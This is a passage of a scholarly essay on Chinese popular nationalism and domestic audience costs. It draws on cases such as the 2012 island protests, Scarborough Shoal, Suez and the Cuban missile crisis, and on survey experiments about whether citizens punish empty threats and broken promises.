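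The 2012 protests over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkaku Islands, were larger. In April the governor of Tokyo, Shintaro Ishihara, announced a plan to buy three of the islands from their private owner. *Chinese Nationalism and the "Gray Zone"* (Chubb 2021) uses official statements, media coverage and internet search data to reconstruct what followed. In August the Chinese authorities did not stop Hong Kong activists from sailing to the islands, and state media covered the voyage live. That weekend people protested in about forty Chinese cities, and censors deleted fewer social media posts than usual.

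If this was a warning to Tokyo, it did not stop Yoshihiko Noda's government from buying the islands in September. The government presented the purchase as less provocative than letting Ishihara have them. On 14 September Chinese government ships began regular patrols within 12 nautical miles of the islands, and over the next two days the protests grew and became violent in places. Wallace and Weiss counted 377 anti-Japanese protests during the 2012 wave, in 208 of the 287 Chinese cities they studied.

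Weiss thinks the patrols were partly an attempt to defuse hawkish pressure, which would mean that the public had pushed leaders into a tougher policy. Chubb doubts this. State media had discussed regular patrols since March, and assembling ships from all three regional fleets took preparation. The violent protests also began after the patrols did. By 18 September propaganda officials were telling the media to play down China's retaliation, which would make little sense if the retaliation was meant to satisfy an angry public.

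Chubb does think that public anger probably forced some other steps, such as the cancellation of events marking forty years of diplomatic relations with Japan and China's absence from a World Bank meeting in Tokyo. These steps harmed relations with Japan, but only slightly compared with challenging its control of the waters. Japan did not try to drive the patrols away, and Chubb suggests it was deterred partly by the risk of further escalation, which the crowds made vivid.

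### Whether the anger came before the policy

When a government takes a hard line that its public demands, it can be hard to tell whether it is giving in to the public or wanted the policy anyway, as the dispute over the patrols shows. Chubb tests this by asking whether leaders would have preferred a milder policy and whether public attention rose before or after the decision.

Chubb applied the test to nine Chinese actions at sea between 2006 and 2016. Popular nationalism could plausibly have contributed to three of them, and even in those it was unclear whether Beijing would have acted differently without it. In most cases, searches on Baidu, China's main search engine, surged after China acted. New patrol ships, valuable fishing and energy resources, and challenges to China's legal claims were usually enough to explain the policy.

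China also sometimes held back when the public was angry. In October 2011 it handled a fishing incident with the Philippines in the Spratly Islands through diplomacy, despite heavy media coverage and online criticism. In May 2014 it responded quietly when the Philippines arrested a Chinese fishing crew and convicted them of poaching. Both responses should have been very difficult if public anger tightly constrained leaders.

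The government can also prepare the public for a milder policy. The political scientist Frances Yaping Wang studied 19 diplomatic crises over Chinese territorial disputes. In 2016, an international tribunal ruled against China's claims in the South China Sea. *The Dog That Barks* (2018), the University of Notre Dame's announcement of a lecture on Wang's research, describes the argument that Beijing then used a media campaign to calm a militant public, which allowed it to respond moderately.

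### Scarborough Shoal and the effect of vividness

Chubb (2026), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling*, argues that an outpouring of public anger can influence foreign officials by making a threat more vivid, so that officials who have heard many warnings notice this one. In Chubb's account, a government that visibly manages the anger also assures these officials that they can avoid the danger by complying. Earlier theories suggested that public anger would influence foreigners only if leaders were politically vulnerable or accepted the risks of street protest.

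Chubb's main case is the 2012 confrontation at Scarborough Shoal, an atoll about 125 nautical miles from the Philippine island of Luzon. On 10 April the Philippine navy found eight Chinese boats there carrying giant clams and coral, and two Chinese patrol ships blocked it from arresting the crews. Official Chinese statements softened later in April, but in early May China sent more ships and began to keep Philippine boats out.

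Chubb's 2021 study traces the public reaction day by day. On 8 May the foreign ministry published a warning from vice-minister Fu Ying to Philippine diplomats that China had made every kind of preparation for the situation to get worse. State television and newspapers covered the warning. Over the next two days, Baidu's search index for the shoal reached about 160,000, four times its April peak, and the dispute was the top trending topic on Weibo, China's largest microblogging platform, for about 24 hours. The foreign ministry said at two successive press conferences that the Philippines had provoked a strong reaction among the Chinese people.

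Then the government eased the pressure. On 11 and 12 May, the foreign ministry announced that talks had resumed, the defence ministry denied preparing for war, and the *Global Times*, a nationalist newspaper run by the Communist Party, said that the public need not follow the matter closely. The Philippine ships had left by early June, but Chinese ships stayed, and China has controlled the shoal ever since.

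In Weiss's account, protest is a credible signal because the government might lose control of the crowd or find it too damaging to disappoint, whereas in Chubb's, the government's evident control reassures the other side. Both can be right if control is strong but incomplete. But the more complete it is, the less a public outburst constrains leaders. The online anger of 2012 could have helped China at Scarborough Shoal even if no Chinese leader would have suffered for backing down, so China's success there is not evidence of an audience cost.

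It is also hard to tell how much the anger contributed. Remarks by Philippine leaders suggest it may have influenced their decision to accept the new situation, but they also faced more Chinese ships than they could match, new restrictions on banana exports and a halt to much Chinese tourism. A vivid threat may also provoke resistance. In *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, Chubb (2024) surveyed experts across the region. They took Chinese anger as a sign of resolve, but it made them more inclined to stand firm.

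The assurance at Scarborough Shoal was also narrow. The Philippines avoided a fight by withdrawing, but China did not withdraw in return, and its ships later used water cannon on Philippine vessels that approached.

### Who drives online nationalism

Online anger would constrain leaders more if it came from citizens than if officials produced it. The University of Michigan's *Fans, not celebrities, drive nationalism on Chinese social media* (2025) describes a study of more than 8 million Weibo posts and comments from 2019, when protests in Hong Kong set off a wave of nationalism on the mainland. Ji Yeon Hong and three colleagues used machine learning to classify the messages. They found that more nationalism among fans predicted more patriotic posts by celebrities later, while celebrities' posts had little measurable effect on fans.

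The researchers found this pattern only among celebrities and fans who generally agreed with the government. Among those with more independent or pro-democracy views, fans' nationalism did not predict what celebrities posted. So ordinary users can push public figures towards nationalism, but the evidence comes from the users for whom doing so is safest. Celebrities who fear losing fans are also much easier to pressure than a general secretary. The study measured pressure on celebrities and does not show that fans changed government policy.

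Studies of actual disputes with foreign countries also find grassroots influence. *From environmental concerns to nationalist waves*, a 2026 study of Weibo posts about Japan's release of treated wastewater from the Fukushima nuclear plant, describes state institutions, influential bloggers and ordinary users as shaping nationalist discussion. *How Crisis Visibility Conditions Public Opinion Influence on Foreign Policy*, a Duke University study, found that negative sentiment rose most in highly visible crises, particularly in response to nationalist bloggers rather than state media. The Chinese government escalated in the visible crises and held back in the less visible one.

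Escalation in more visible crises suggests public pressure, but the Chinese government influences which crises become visible. At Scarborough Shoal, the government's own media campaign produced the largest surge of attention. If officials publicise disputes they already plan to escalate, the more visible disputes will escalate more often even if the public has no influence.

Popular nationalism can be dangerous to the authorities even when they can control it. *Nationalism on Weibo*, an older study of more than 6,000 posts by 146 opinion leaders, found that outbursts of nationalism could come with criticism of the regime. This supports Weiss's starting point that anger at foreigners can turn against the government, and gives the censors a reason to watch patriotic users closely.

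Chinese state media and online platforms can push back against extreme nationalism even when its target is Japan. *Gripped by Fear* (Stevens 2025) describes the aftermath of a knife attack in which a Chinese citizen died trying to stop the attacker. Some social media users called the victim a traitor. The *Global Times*, normally jingoistic, rejected these views, and Weibo and other platforms had to publish statements against stirring up extreme nationalism.

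### The dispute with Japan since 2025

On 7 November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival and so allow its forces to intervene. This infuriated Beijing, and over the following year China reimposed a ban on Japanese seafood, restricted exports of rare-earth minerals and warned tourists not to visit Japan (Johnson and Yoshida 2026, *Few signs of thaw in Japan-China relations*, The Japan Times). Exports of yttrium oxide to Japan fell by 98 per cent in the first nine months of 2026.

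No wave of street protest comparable to those of 2005 and 2012 appears to have accompanied these measures. State media have instead publicised demonstrations in Japan. In June 2026 the Global Times' *Some Japanese citizens apologize in front of Chinese embassy in Tokyo* covered a small gathering against Takaichi's remarks, and in August People's Daily Online's *Large protest held in Tokyo, online against Takaichi government's distorted view* (2026) reported a rally that organisers said drew 15,000 people to the Japanese parliament. Such coverage lets the government present public opinion as on its side without encouraging protests in China.

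China had shown resolve without needing street protests, through trade restrictions that also cost its own exporters money. On a simple reading of Weiss, the lack of protests should have been a sign that Beijing wanted to cooperate, but in November 2026 Takaichi left a regional summit in China without formal talks with Xi, according to Japan Today's *Takaichi leaves China without summit with Xi on APEC sidelines*.

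Weiss's interview suggests one reason for the quiet. Up to 2014, the Chinese government had prevented street protests over Taiwan because they might alienate Taiwanese voters and put leaders under pressure to take military action. Takaichi's remarks involved both Japan, the subject that had most often brought Chinese crowds out, and Taiwan. The government's caution suggests that leaders take the binding effect of protest seriously, at least when it might commit them to a war. But foreigners could learn little from the absence of protests, because nobody was visibly trying to hold one.

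### Why the street supports threats better than restraint

Nationalist crowds punish leaders for giving way to foreigners, which makes them useful for enforcing threats, though even among threats the pressure doesn't apply to all. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* reports survey experiments in which Chinese citizens disapproved of inaction after explicit threats but approved of vague threats that were not carried out.

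Nationalists may see a promise of restraint as a concession, so they will probably be pleased if a leader promises not to build on a disputed reef and then builds on it. In the earlier worked example, the leader kept a promise because breaking it brought a gain of 10 and an expected loss of 11.2. If nationalist approval adds 5 to the gain, the total of 15 exceeds the expected loss and the leader breaks the promise. A foreign government should then trust the promise less because the public is paying attention. Nationalists will neither enforce nor undermine a promise about something they don't care about.

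Chinese leaders can also resist public pressure against restraint. In June 2011, after Chinese vessels had cut or snagged the cables of two Vietnamese survey ships, online searches about the South China Sea reached a record high and internet users predicted war. At the height of the tension, the foreign ministry publicly promised not to use or threaten force. By the end of the month the two governments had agreed to settle the dispute through negotiation, and Chubb found that China behaved with more restraint at sea for the rest of the year. A leader who can disappoint nationalists this easily is freer to keep a promise of restraint, but can also back down from a threat.

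Weiss's argument applies to assurance mainly when a government stops protests. A government that bans a popular demonstration against a foreign country loses some standing at home, and a government that planned to escalate would have less reason to accept that loss. But the loss comes at the time of the ban. The students China's government kept at home in 2001 would not have come out to punish it for breaking its word a year later. Stopping a protest is therefore a sunk-cost signal of what a government wants now, and it does not tie the government's hands later.

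Foreigners can also misread the signal. Wallace and Weiss stress that local officials' fears of instability help determine where protests occur, and Weiss warns against drawing conclusions from Beijing and Shanghai, where the police are especially vigilant. Leaders can ban protests even while taking a hard line abroad. In May 2014, after China had moved an oil rig into waters that Vietnam also claimed, riots in Vietnam killed several Chinese workers. The Chinese media covered the deaths with restraint, and Weiss suspects that the authorities shut down calls for protest because China already controlled the nearby Paracel Islands and did not need to show more resolve.

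## The case that autocrats can escape punishment

Senior officials and nationalist crowds have both helped to bring down leaders who seemed weak towards foreigners, but sceptics argue that most leaders see such trouble coming and can avoid it. They can make vague threats, hide a policy's outcome from the public, or explain a retreat in a way that people accept. Some sceptics also doubt that audiences care much about broken commitments, even in democracies.

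If audiences don't care whether a leader keeps a promise, the leader can't make it more believable, at home or abroad, by making it in public and risking punishment for breaking it. If audiences do care but leaders can usually avoid being punished, a foreign government can still learn something from a leader who could avoid punishment and chooses not to.

### Few clear cases even in democracies

In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for audience costs in crises after 1945 in which a democracy threatened an autocracy. They studied in depth the four that seemed most favourable to the theory. They found no clear case in which the public had opposed military action but still punished its leader for not carrying out a threat to use it, which would have been the most convincing evidence.

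One reason is that leaders rarely make threats clear enough for anyone to hold them to. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's earlier study of twentieth-century crises found no threats that created a commitment the leader did not already have. Leaders preferred to warn of "grave consequences" without saying what they would be, because they wanted to find out how determined the other side was before deciding whether to fight. Snyder and Borghard also argue that voters mostly judge whether a policy is wise, and that they worry about national honour whether or not anyone has made a threat.

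The Suez crisis of 1956 is their clearest example. After Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal, Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to invade Egypt. They then issued an ultimatum demanding that the Israeli and Egyptian armies withdraw from the canal and that Egypt let British and French troops occupy positions along it. When Egypt refused, British and French forces bombed its airfields and landed at the northern end of the canal. They stopped on 6 November, after the United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to credit.

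In September, 49 per cent of British respondents had opposed giving Egypt an ultimatum of this kind, and 34 per cent had supported it. A few days after the ceasefire, 53 per cent agreed with Prime Minister Anthony Eden's handling of the situation. In December, 53 per cent thought Britain had been right to accept the ceasefire, and 34 per cent thought it should have fought on. Eden resigned in January because of ill health, and his party increased its majority at the next election. The French prime minister, Guy Mollet, won a confidence vote by 325 to 210. Some Conservatives who had wanted force all along complained about the withdrawal, but most of Eden's critics accused him of using force unwisely and of lying to parliament about Israel.

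President Jimmy Carter did suffer at home over the Iranian hostage crisis, which began when students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. By January 58 per cent of Americans thought he should have acted more strongly. Shortly before he first publicly threatened military action to free the hostages, in April, 71 per cent agreed that the crisis made the United States look weak and helpless. A rescue attempt failed a week after the threat, and no other military action followed. Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaints about a gap between Carter's threats and his actions, though pollsters never asked about one.

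The Cuban missile crisis offers more support for audience costs. In September 1962 President John F. Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. When he learned in October that it had, he regretted the warning because it made doing nothing more dangerous. One of his advisers feared that inaction would cost the Democrats the House of Representatives. But the public had wanted tougher action against Cuba before the warning, and according to one adviser Kennedy had given it to satisfy domestic critics. The warning had also left him some choice in how to respond. "We said we'd act," the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told colleagues. "Well, how will we act?"

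In the remaining case, the 1962 war between China and India, China was the target. Indian Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru published his uncompromising letters to Beijing, and some historians think the resulting anger trapped him. Snyder and Borghard reply that Nehru already wanted a hard line. Indians supported it because they saw China as an aggressor and expected to win.

Snyder and Borghard also doubt that autocrats understand the pressures on democratic leaders. Research on a 1959 Politburo meeting suggests that Mao Zedong took criticism in the Indian press as a sign that India's government supported rebels in Tibet. If he didn't realise that Indian editors could write what they liked, he probably couldn't judge how public opinion might affect Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru. During the crisis of 1954–55 over islands near Taiwan, many Americans protested when President Dwight Eisenhower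 threatened to use nuclear weapons, yet China eventually backed down. Voters who disliked the threat were unlikely to punish Eisenhower for dropping it, so fear of an audience cost doesn't easily explain China's decision.

Marc Trachtenberg's *Audience Costs* (2012) examined about a dozen great-power crises and reached a similar conclusion. In Slantchev's summary, it argues that democratic leaders can tie their hands but prefer not to, that opponents ignore them when they do, and that other factors explain the outcomes better. Slantchev replied that part of this criticism is misdirected, because audience-cost theory does not specify which kinds of regime can generate the costs.

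### Whether historians could have seen the costs

The usual answer to these histories is that leaders who expect a heavy audience cost avoid incurring it, which is known as the selection problem. Suez fits this quite well. If Eden had expected the public to throw him out for backing down, he might never have issued the ultimatum, or might have fought on despite the American pressure. We can therefore learn little from his experience about leaders who face a less forgiving public.

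Snyder and Borghard think this answer goes too far. A threat can commit a leader only if backing down carries some risk of punishment, and leaders do sometimes back down, so historians should find at least a few who were punished. That is fair, but a small number of cases can't settle the question. In the first worked example, a leader who broke a promise had a one-in-five chance of punishment. Four leaders who each took that chance would all escape about 41 per cent of the time.

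Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, share the sceptics' doubts about the theory but not their confidence in the historical evidence. They argue that process tracing, the step-by-step study of a crisis to find what caused each decision, is much less effective at assessing audience costs than Trachtenberg believes.

Audience costs are hard to identify in historical cases because they depend on a comparison nobody can observe, such as how popular Carter would have been if he had never threatened Iran. A voter who already wanted military action may have become angrier when Carter threatened it and didn't follow through, and that extra anger would be an audience cost. Snyder and Borghard could miss it because they looked for a public that had opposed force before the threat. But the unfulfilled threat probably didn't add much anger, since so many Americans were unhappy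 before Carter made it.

Snyder and Borghard limit their argument to threats, and only part of it applies to promises. If voters care more about policy than consistency, they will forgive a leader who breaks a promise not to build a weapon they want. But fear of an unwanted war gives leaders a reason to keep only their threats vague, not their promises of restraint. To settle the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy promised publicly, though not formally, not to invade Cuba, and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. He worried less about making the Cuba promise public because forgoing a risky invasion would not make allies doubt American protection.

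### What citizens can learn from a controlled press

Even citizens who care about a broken commitment may not be able to tell whether the leader had a good reason for breaking it. Branislav Slantchev modeled this problem, first in *The Watchful Eye* (2004) and then in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs* (2006). He assumes that sensible citizens want to punish a leader only for doing something they would have opposed if they had known what the leader knew, so they won't punish an honest mistake or a reasonable bluff.

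The model has a leader, an opposition that wants the leader's job, and citizens. The leader and the opposition know whether the current policy is good or bad, but the citizens don't. Events then unfold as follows:

1. The leader continues the policy or drops it.
2. If the leader continues it, the opposition endorses or criticises it.
3. If the opposition criticises it, the leader can repress the opposition, at some cost.
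4. If the policy has continued, citizens see a report of how it turned out, which may be wrong.
5. Citizens keep the leader or choose the opposition. If the leader has repressed the opposition, they can remove the leader only by revolting.

How much citizens learn from politicians depends on how easily the leader can repress critics. In an autocracy, where repression is easy, the leader would silence any critic, so the opposition endorses everything and citizens learn nothing from its endorsement. Citizens also learn nothing from the opposition's criticism in a democracy, where repression is very difficult, because the opposition can say whatever might win it office.

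Citizens can rely on what politicians say only when the cost of repression is neither too low nor too high. The leader would then repress unfair criticism of a good policy but would rather lose office than repress fair criticism of a bad one. The range is narrow. In Slantchev's numerical example, where the cost can be anything between 0 and 1, it runs from about 0.66 to a little over 0.73.

In this model, elections alone don't produce audience costs, but democracies can still have them because independent media give citizens another source of information. Potter and Baum (2010) likewise argue in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* that leaders can use audience costs to make commitments credible only where the media are effective and independent.

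An invented example shows how much the media can matter. Suppose citizens first think a policy is equally likely to be good or bad. A free press reports 80 per cent of good policies as successes and 80 per cent of bad ones as failures. A controlled press reports 99 per cent of good policies as successes, but also 90 per cent of bad ones. As in Slantchev's model, the chance that citizens re-elect the leader equals the probability, in their view after seeing the report, that the policy was good.

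| | Free press | Controlled press |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the policy was good after a report of success | 80% | 52% |
| Belief that the policy was good after a report of failure | 20% | 9% |
| Leader's average chance of staying after a good policy | 68% | 52% |
| Leader's average chance of staying after a bad policy | 32% | 48% |
| Cost to the leader of a bad policy | 36 points | 4 points |

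The controlled press protects the leader even though it doesn't fool citizens. They know that it nearly always reports success, so those reports barely change their minds. They would believe a report of failure, but censors allow one for only a tenth of bad policies.

Slantchev uses "audience cost" more broadly than most research on threats does. He counts any fall in a leader's chance of staying in office that occurs when citizens infer something unfavourable about the leader's policies, whether or not the leader had made a commitment. His model includes no foreign government and no promise. It helps explain when citizens could judge a leader who broke a promise, but not how much extra punishment the promise would bring.

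It also provides little evidence about party elites, who often know what the government has done without reading about it. They may still keep quiet for the same reason as the opposition in the model, if the leader loses little by arresting anyone who complains.

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco find that a free press raises audience costs, which gives Slantchev some support. But their estimates for party-led autocracies are about as high as those for democracies, which is hard to explain if only well-informed citizens can punish a leader. Either party officials can punish these leaders too, or the leaders are cautious in disputes for some other reason.

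The lack of information should matter even more for a promise of restraint. When a leader abandons a threat, citizens are unsure only whether the decision was right, but if a government breaks its promise in secret, they don't know it was broken.

### How leaders explain a concession

A public that knows its leader has backed down may still accept an explanation. In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2018) tested several explanations in a 2015 survey experiment in China about a hypothetical conflict with Japan. They compared approval of a leader who simply made concessions with approval of one who also took another step or offered a justification.

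| What accompanied the concession | Approval compared with a plain concession |
|---|---|
| A pledge to use economic sanctions instead of force | Higher |
| An appeal to China's peaceful identity | Higher |
| A reminder of what conflict would cost China's development | Higher |
| Acceptance of United Nations mediation | Higher |
| Military threats from the United States | Lower |

After American threats, approval fell especially sharply among nationalists and hawks. Quek and Johnston conclude that American attempts to force China to back down could make backing down harder for Chinese leaders, if public opinion constrains them at all. Their respondents seem to have been less troubled by concessions themselves than by seeing their leader give in to a stronger country.

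The other four results show only that leaders can soften the reaction to a concession. If dropping a threat lowers a leader's approval by 15 points and a good explanation restores 10, the leader still loses 5. To find out whether an explanation can eliminate an audience cost, researchers would have to compare a leader who drops a threat and explains why with one who never made the threat.

A leader may not need to remove all of the expected loss from breaking a promise. In the first worked example, that loss was 11.2, just enough to outweigh a gain of 10. If an explanation reduces the chance of punishment from 0.4 to 0.35, the expected loss falls to 9.8 and the leader breaks the promise.

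Elected leaders can also reduce audience costs by explaining why they backed down. Snyder and Borghard cite an American experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz in which these costs were much smaller when a president said that new information had made backing down wise. But a Chinese leader's critics have much less opportunity than a president's opponents to dispute such a claim in public.

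Quek has since run more experiments on how leaders get out of commitments, which the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page summarises. During the trade war between the United States and China, Quek and John Koo found ways for the Chinese government to present a concession as a win and so reduce its domestic audience costs. But they also found that the United States could undermine this effect in China by claiming a win to its own public, even if the United States had backed down.

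A foreign government can also help its opponent to back down. Quek found that reassurance from the other side, a counterthreat or an appeal to norms could each reduce public punishment of a leader who did so. Another study, which Quek conducted in Japan with Shoko Kohama and Atsushi Tago, found that explanations that reduced a leader's losses at home generally did not repair the leader's reputation abroad.

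Formal promises, such as alliances, may be harder to explain away than threats. Quek, Mark Souva and Weifang Xu studied how people react when a democratic leader fails to honour an alliance. Several excuses that work for an abandoned threat did not work for a broken alliance, although people were more forgiving when honouring it would have been costly. A public that can read the treaty and hear the opposition quote it is better able to reject excuses than a censored one.

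None of these experiments tested excuses for breaking a promise of restraint in China. The explanations that worked in Quek and Johnston's study all justify avoiding a fight, so they would make such a promise easier to keep. A leader who had used force after promising not to could hardly appeal to China's peaceful identity. Blaming a foreign threat would make more sense, and the nationalists who objected most to backing down under American pressure might be the easiest to persuade.

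### Threats that are vague enough to drop

A leader can also avoid punishment by never making a clear commitment. As noted earlier, Weiss and Allan Dafoe found in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019) that Chinese citizens punish explicit threats but not vague ones. They ran two survey experiments, one describing a hypothetical crisis and the other reminding respondents of selected recent events so that they were judging their real government.

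Respondents disapproved of inaction after explicit threats but approved of vague bluster. Their disapproval is evidence against the strongest version of the sceptics' case, in which audiences don't care about empty threats, and Li and Chen's experiments in China also found disapproval of leaders who backed down. But a Chinese leader can apparently still gain popularity by talking tough and then do nothing, as long as the talk never becomes specific.

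If foreign governments know this, they should pay little attention to vague Chinese threats and more to explicit ones. China's record in maritime disputes is at least consistent with this advice. Tønnesson (2023) argues in *When and How China De-escalates in Crises* that over three decades China has tended to back down when it risked a major conflict, while using heavy rhetoric, and to advance when it expected little resistance. The rhetoric may have made retreat easier at home, but any cautious government would avoid a major war with or without such rhetoric.

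Leaders can be just as vague when they promise restraint. Almost any action is compatible with a general commitment to peace in the region. If a leader promises not to station missiles on a particular island, however, inspectors could find the missiles and citizens could recognise the breach. A government that wants the other side's leaders to risk punishment at home therefore has a reason to insist on specific wording, and to be suspicious if they resist it.

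### Propaganda that calms the public

Autocratic governments sometimes publicise foreign crises and humiliations that they could have played down. They may do this to make it harder for themselves to compromise. Chubb and Wang (2023), in *Authoritarian propaganda campaigns on foreign affairs*, consider other motives. A government might want to mobilise its supporters, threaten a foreign state, pacify the public or distract it from problems at home. They argue that scholars have often treated these explanations as rivals when more than one can be true.

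They apply this to China's campaign over the South China Sea arbitration, which Wang's other work describes as calming a militant public after the 2016 ruling. Angry coverage could calm people because those who think their government shares their anger have less reason to demand that it prove itself by using force. The campaign also lets officials, rather than bloggers, decide what counts as a strong response. Weiss and Dafoe's finding that citizens approve of bluster makes this more plausible.

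Foreign governments can easily misread angry headlines in the Chinese press. A week of them might mean that Beijing is preparing its public for a confrontation or that it has already decided to avoid one. If foreign governments believe that the anger prevents the leader from backing down, they may make concessions to a government that was about to compromise anyway.

The Chinese government can also argue openly for moderation. In national survey experiments, also described on the University of Hong Kong page, Quek and Samuel Chan tested the kinds of arguments that officials use to contain hostility to foreigners. The arguments made citizens more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, even when citizens' feelings about that rival did not change. Highly patriotic citizens were harder to persuade, unless they noticed that the government was trying to persuade them. They may have cared more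 about following the government's lead than about the argument.

Nationalist propaganda may make people less critical of their government in general. In a field experiment from 2025–26, Fisman, Li and Miao found that nationalist videos reduced critical feedback on a draft law by 4.8 percentage points. Weiss emphasised the danger that patriotic feeling would turn against the government, but here it seems to have protected the government from criticism. The two findings are compatible, because commenting on a law after watching a video is very different from being in an angry crowd. The experiment did not test whether the videos would protect a leader who had broken a promise to another country.

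Yue (2021), in *Harnessing the Masses*, studied how Chinese foreign policy and public opinion affect each other, drawing partly on experiments about the trade war. Yue found that the state strongly influences what people discuss and can mobilise nationalism in support of its policies, but warned against exaggerating its control over what they think.

Officials who can use newspapers and censors to calm nationalists can more easily keep an unpopular promise of restraint. But they can also use them to hide a breach or to persuade people that a foreign government caused it.

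### Why autocrats seldom tie their hands

Susan Hyde and Elizabeth Saunders (2020), in *Recapturing Regime Type in International Relations*, fit some of these findings together by suggesting that institutions give every government a default level of constraint by domestic audiences, usually higher in democracies. Leaders can then change that level to some extent. An autocrat might raise it by allowing a protest, for example, and an elected leader might lower it by acting in secret. An autocrat can therefore sometimes be as constrained as an elected leader, but often only after deciding to accept the constraint.

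If autocrats could make foreigners believe them by risking punishment at home, they would have a useful bargaining tool, yet they seem to use it rarely. Perhaps it doesn't work, because nobody at home would punish them or because foreigners wouldn't believe that anybody could. Or perhaps it works but is too dangerous, since an autocrat who loses power may also be imprisoned or killed. Similarly, in Krosin and Shaver's model of protest, the leaders with most to fear from an uprising allowed the smallest protests.

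Democratic leaders seldom make such commitments either, so their rarity among autocrats is weaker evidence against autocrats than it first appears. Snyder and Diesing found no committing threats by any kind of government. Leaders seem to value the freedom to change their minds, and an autocrat who starts with more of that freedom gives up more by committing.

How leaders behave when they do speak may be more revealing. If autocrats could break explicit threats without being punished at home, they could make such threats freely and drop them whenever it was convenient. China's government has instead often stayed vague, kept protesters off the streets and prepared the public for moderate policies. It would have less reason to do this if it expected no punishment. But it may fear public anger at any sign of weakness, even when no one has made a threat. It may also want to avoid losing credibility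 abroad or being drawn into a war.

Weiss and Dafoe's experiments separate these possibilities better than the historical cases can, because respondents judged similar inaction after different kinds of statement. The results suggest that ordinary Chinese citizens disapprove when a leader fails to carry out a threat, but that the leader can avoid this disapproval by choosing words carefully. They don't show that disapproval would endanger the leader's position.

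If a leader can avoid punishment for breaking a commitment only by wording it vaguely in the first place, an explicit commitment is informative to foreign governments because the leader has given up that protection. It is much less informative if the leader can censor the news, arrest critics or find a good excuse after breaking it. The Chinese government can do all three, though Quek and Johnston's results suggest that excuses work badly when people think their leader has given in to an American threat.

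Autocrats are much less reluctant to promise restraint than to make threats, and they readily sign non-aggression pacts and arms-control treaties. If fear of punishment at home makes them careful about threats, their willingness to make these promises suggests that they either mean to keep them or expect little punishment for breaking them. Other governments can't tell which from the promise alone.

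## Whether citizens punish broken promises as well as failed threats

Survey experiments give some idea of how much trouble at home a government should expect for breaking a promise. Chinese citizens disapprove when their government fails to carry out a threat or breaks a promise to do something for the United Nations. The evidence on promises of restraint comes mainly from the United States, where two similar experiments had different results.

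### Empty threats in China and the United States

Li and Chen (2021), in *Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime*, surveyed 5,375 Chinese adults in three waves in 2014 and 2015. The detailed figures below come from their 2018 preprint, which reports the same number of respondents and the same main finding as the published article's abstract.

The first two waves, with 3,261 respondents, repeated Tomz's American experiment with China in place of the United States. A randomly chosen control group, about a fifth of respondents, read that the Chinese government stayed out when one country invaded its neighbour. The rest read that the government threatened the invader, or used its forces against the invader, and then backed down.

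A verbal threat that was not carried out raised disapproval among Chinese respondents by 12 percentage points, compared with 16 among Americans in Tomz's experiment. The rise was 5.6 points in the first wave, which could easily be due to chance, and 14 in the larger second wave. The overall rise of 12 points falls within the uncertainty range of Tomz's estimate, 10 to 22 points, so Chinese citizens may be no more forgiving than Americans.

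An empty threat raised disapproval in both countries. In the United States, a 12-point fall in approval matched most of the increase. In China, approval fell by only 4.3 points, which isn't statistically significant, and most of the new critics seem to have been people who would otherwise have been neutral.

The two publics also reacted differently when the government had gone further before giving up.

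| What the government did before backing down | Rise in disapproval, China | Rise in disapproval, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Made a verbal threat | 12 | 16 |
| Displayed military force | 7.5 | 16 |
| Used force without casualties | 6.8 | 23 |
| Used force and suffered casualties | 13 | 32 |

Fearon's model assumes that audience costs rise the longer a public confrontation lasts. The American figures fit that assumption, but the Chinese figures don't. Li and Chen suggest that Chinese citizens gave their government some credit for showing its strength, which offset their annoyance at the retreat. If so, a Chinese leader can't easily make backing down harder by escalating, at least where ordinary citizens are concerned.

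In both China and the United States, the audience cost was smaller when the invasion harmed the respondents' own country. In China it was 6.6 points when Chinese interests suffered and 12 when they didn't, and the American figures were 16 and 26. More people probably disapproved of staying out when their own interests were at stake, so fewer were left to turn against the leader over an empty threat. A leader can therefore face wide public disapproval even when the audience cost is small.

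Not all of the 12 points would carry over to a broken promise. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) points out that comparing a leader who stays out with one who backs down mixes several kinds of punishment. Some people dislike inconsistency, some dislike leaders who threaten other countries at all, and some conclude that a leader who has to retreat is incompetent. A leader who promises to stay out of a war has not threatened anyone, so people who dislike threats would have no reason to object to the promise.

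Li and Chen also doubted that the story suited China, whose government officially opposes intervening in other countries. The closest historical parallels for respondents were the wars in Korea and Vietnam, in which the Chinese saw the United States as the invader. For the third wave, Li and Chen wrote a more realistic scenario, which happened to involve a promise.

### A broken promise to send peacekeepers

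In a May 2015 experiment, 2,114 respondents read that a war between two countries had caused a humanitarian crisis and that the United Nations had decided to send peacekeepers. The mission failed in every version, but China's role varied. The control group read that China remained neutral and took no part. A second group read that China promised to take part and did so, a third that it promised but never sent anyone, and a fourth that it sent peacekeepers but withdrew them midway.

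Disapproval was practically the same whether China kept its promise or had never made one. Compared with the control group, disapproval was 7.3 points higher when China sent nobody and 10 points higher when it withdrew. Approval was 9.2 and 11 points lower, respectively, while the neutral share hardly changed, so this time the government lost supporters rather than neutral observers.

The 7.3 points are the better measure of an audience cost because China contributed no peacekeepers in either the third group or the control group, so the two differed mainly in the promise. The respondents who read about a withdrawal may also have objected to the withdrawal itself, for example because it wasted money or left people unprotected. The gap between 7.3 and 10 is also small enough that it could be due to chance.

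This is direct evidence that some ordinary Chinese citizens punish a broken promise to act, even one that has little to do with national honour in the usual sense. China had not challenged a rival or been forced to retreat. The promise concerned a distant war, so nationalist crowds might have ignored it.

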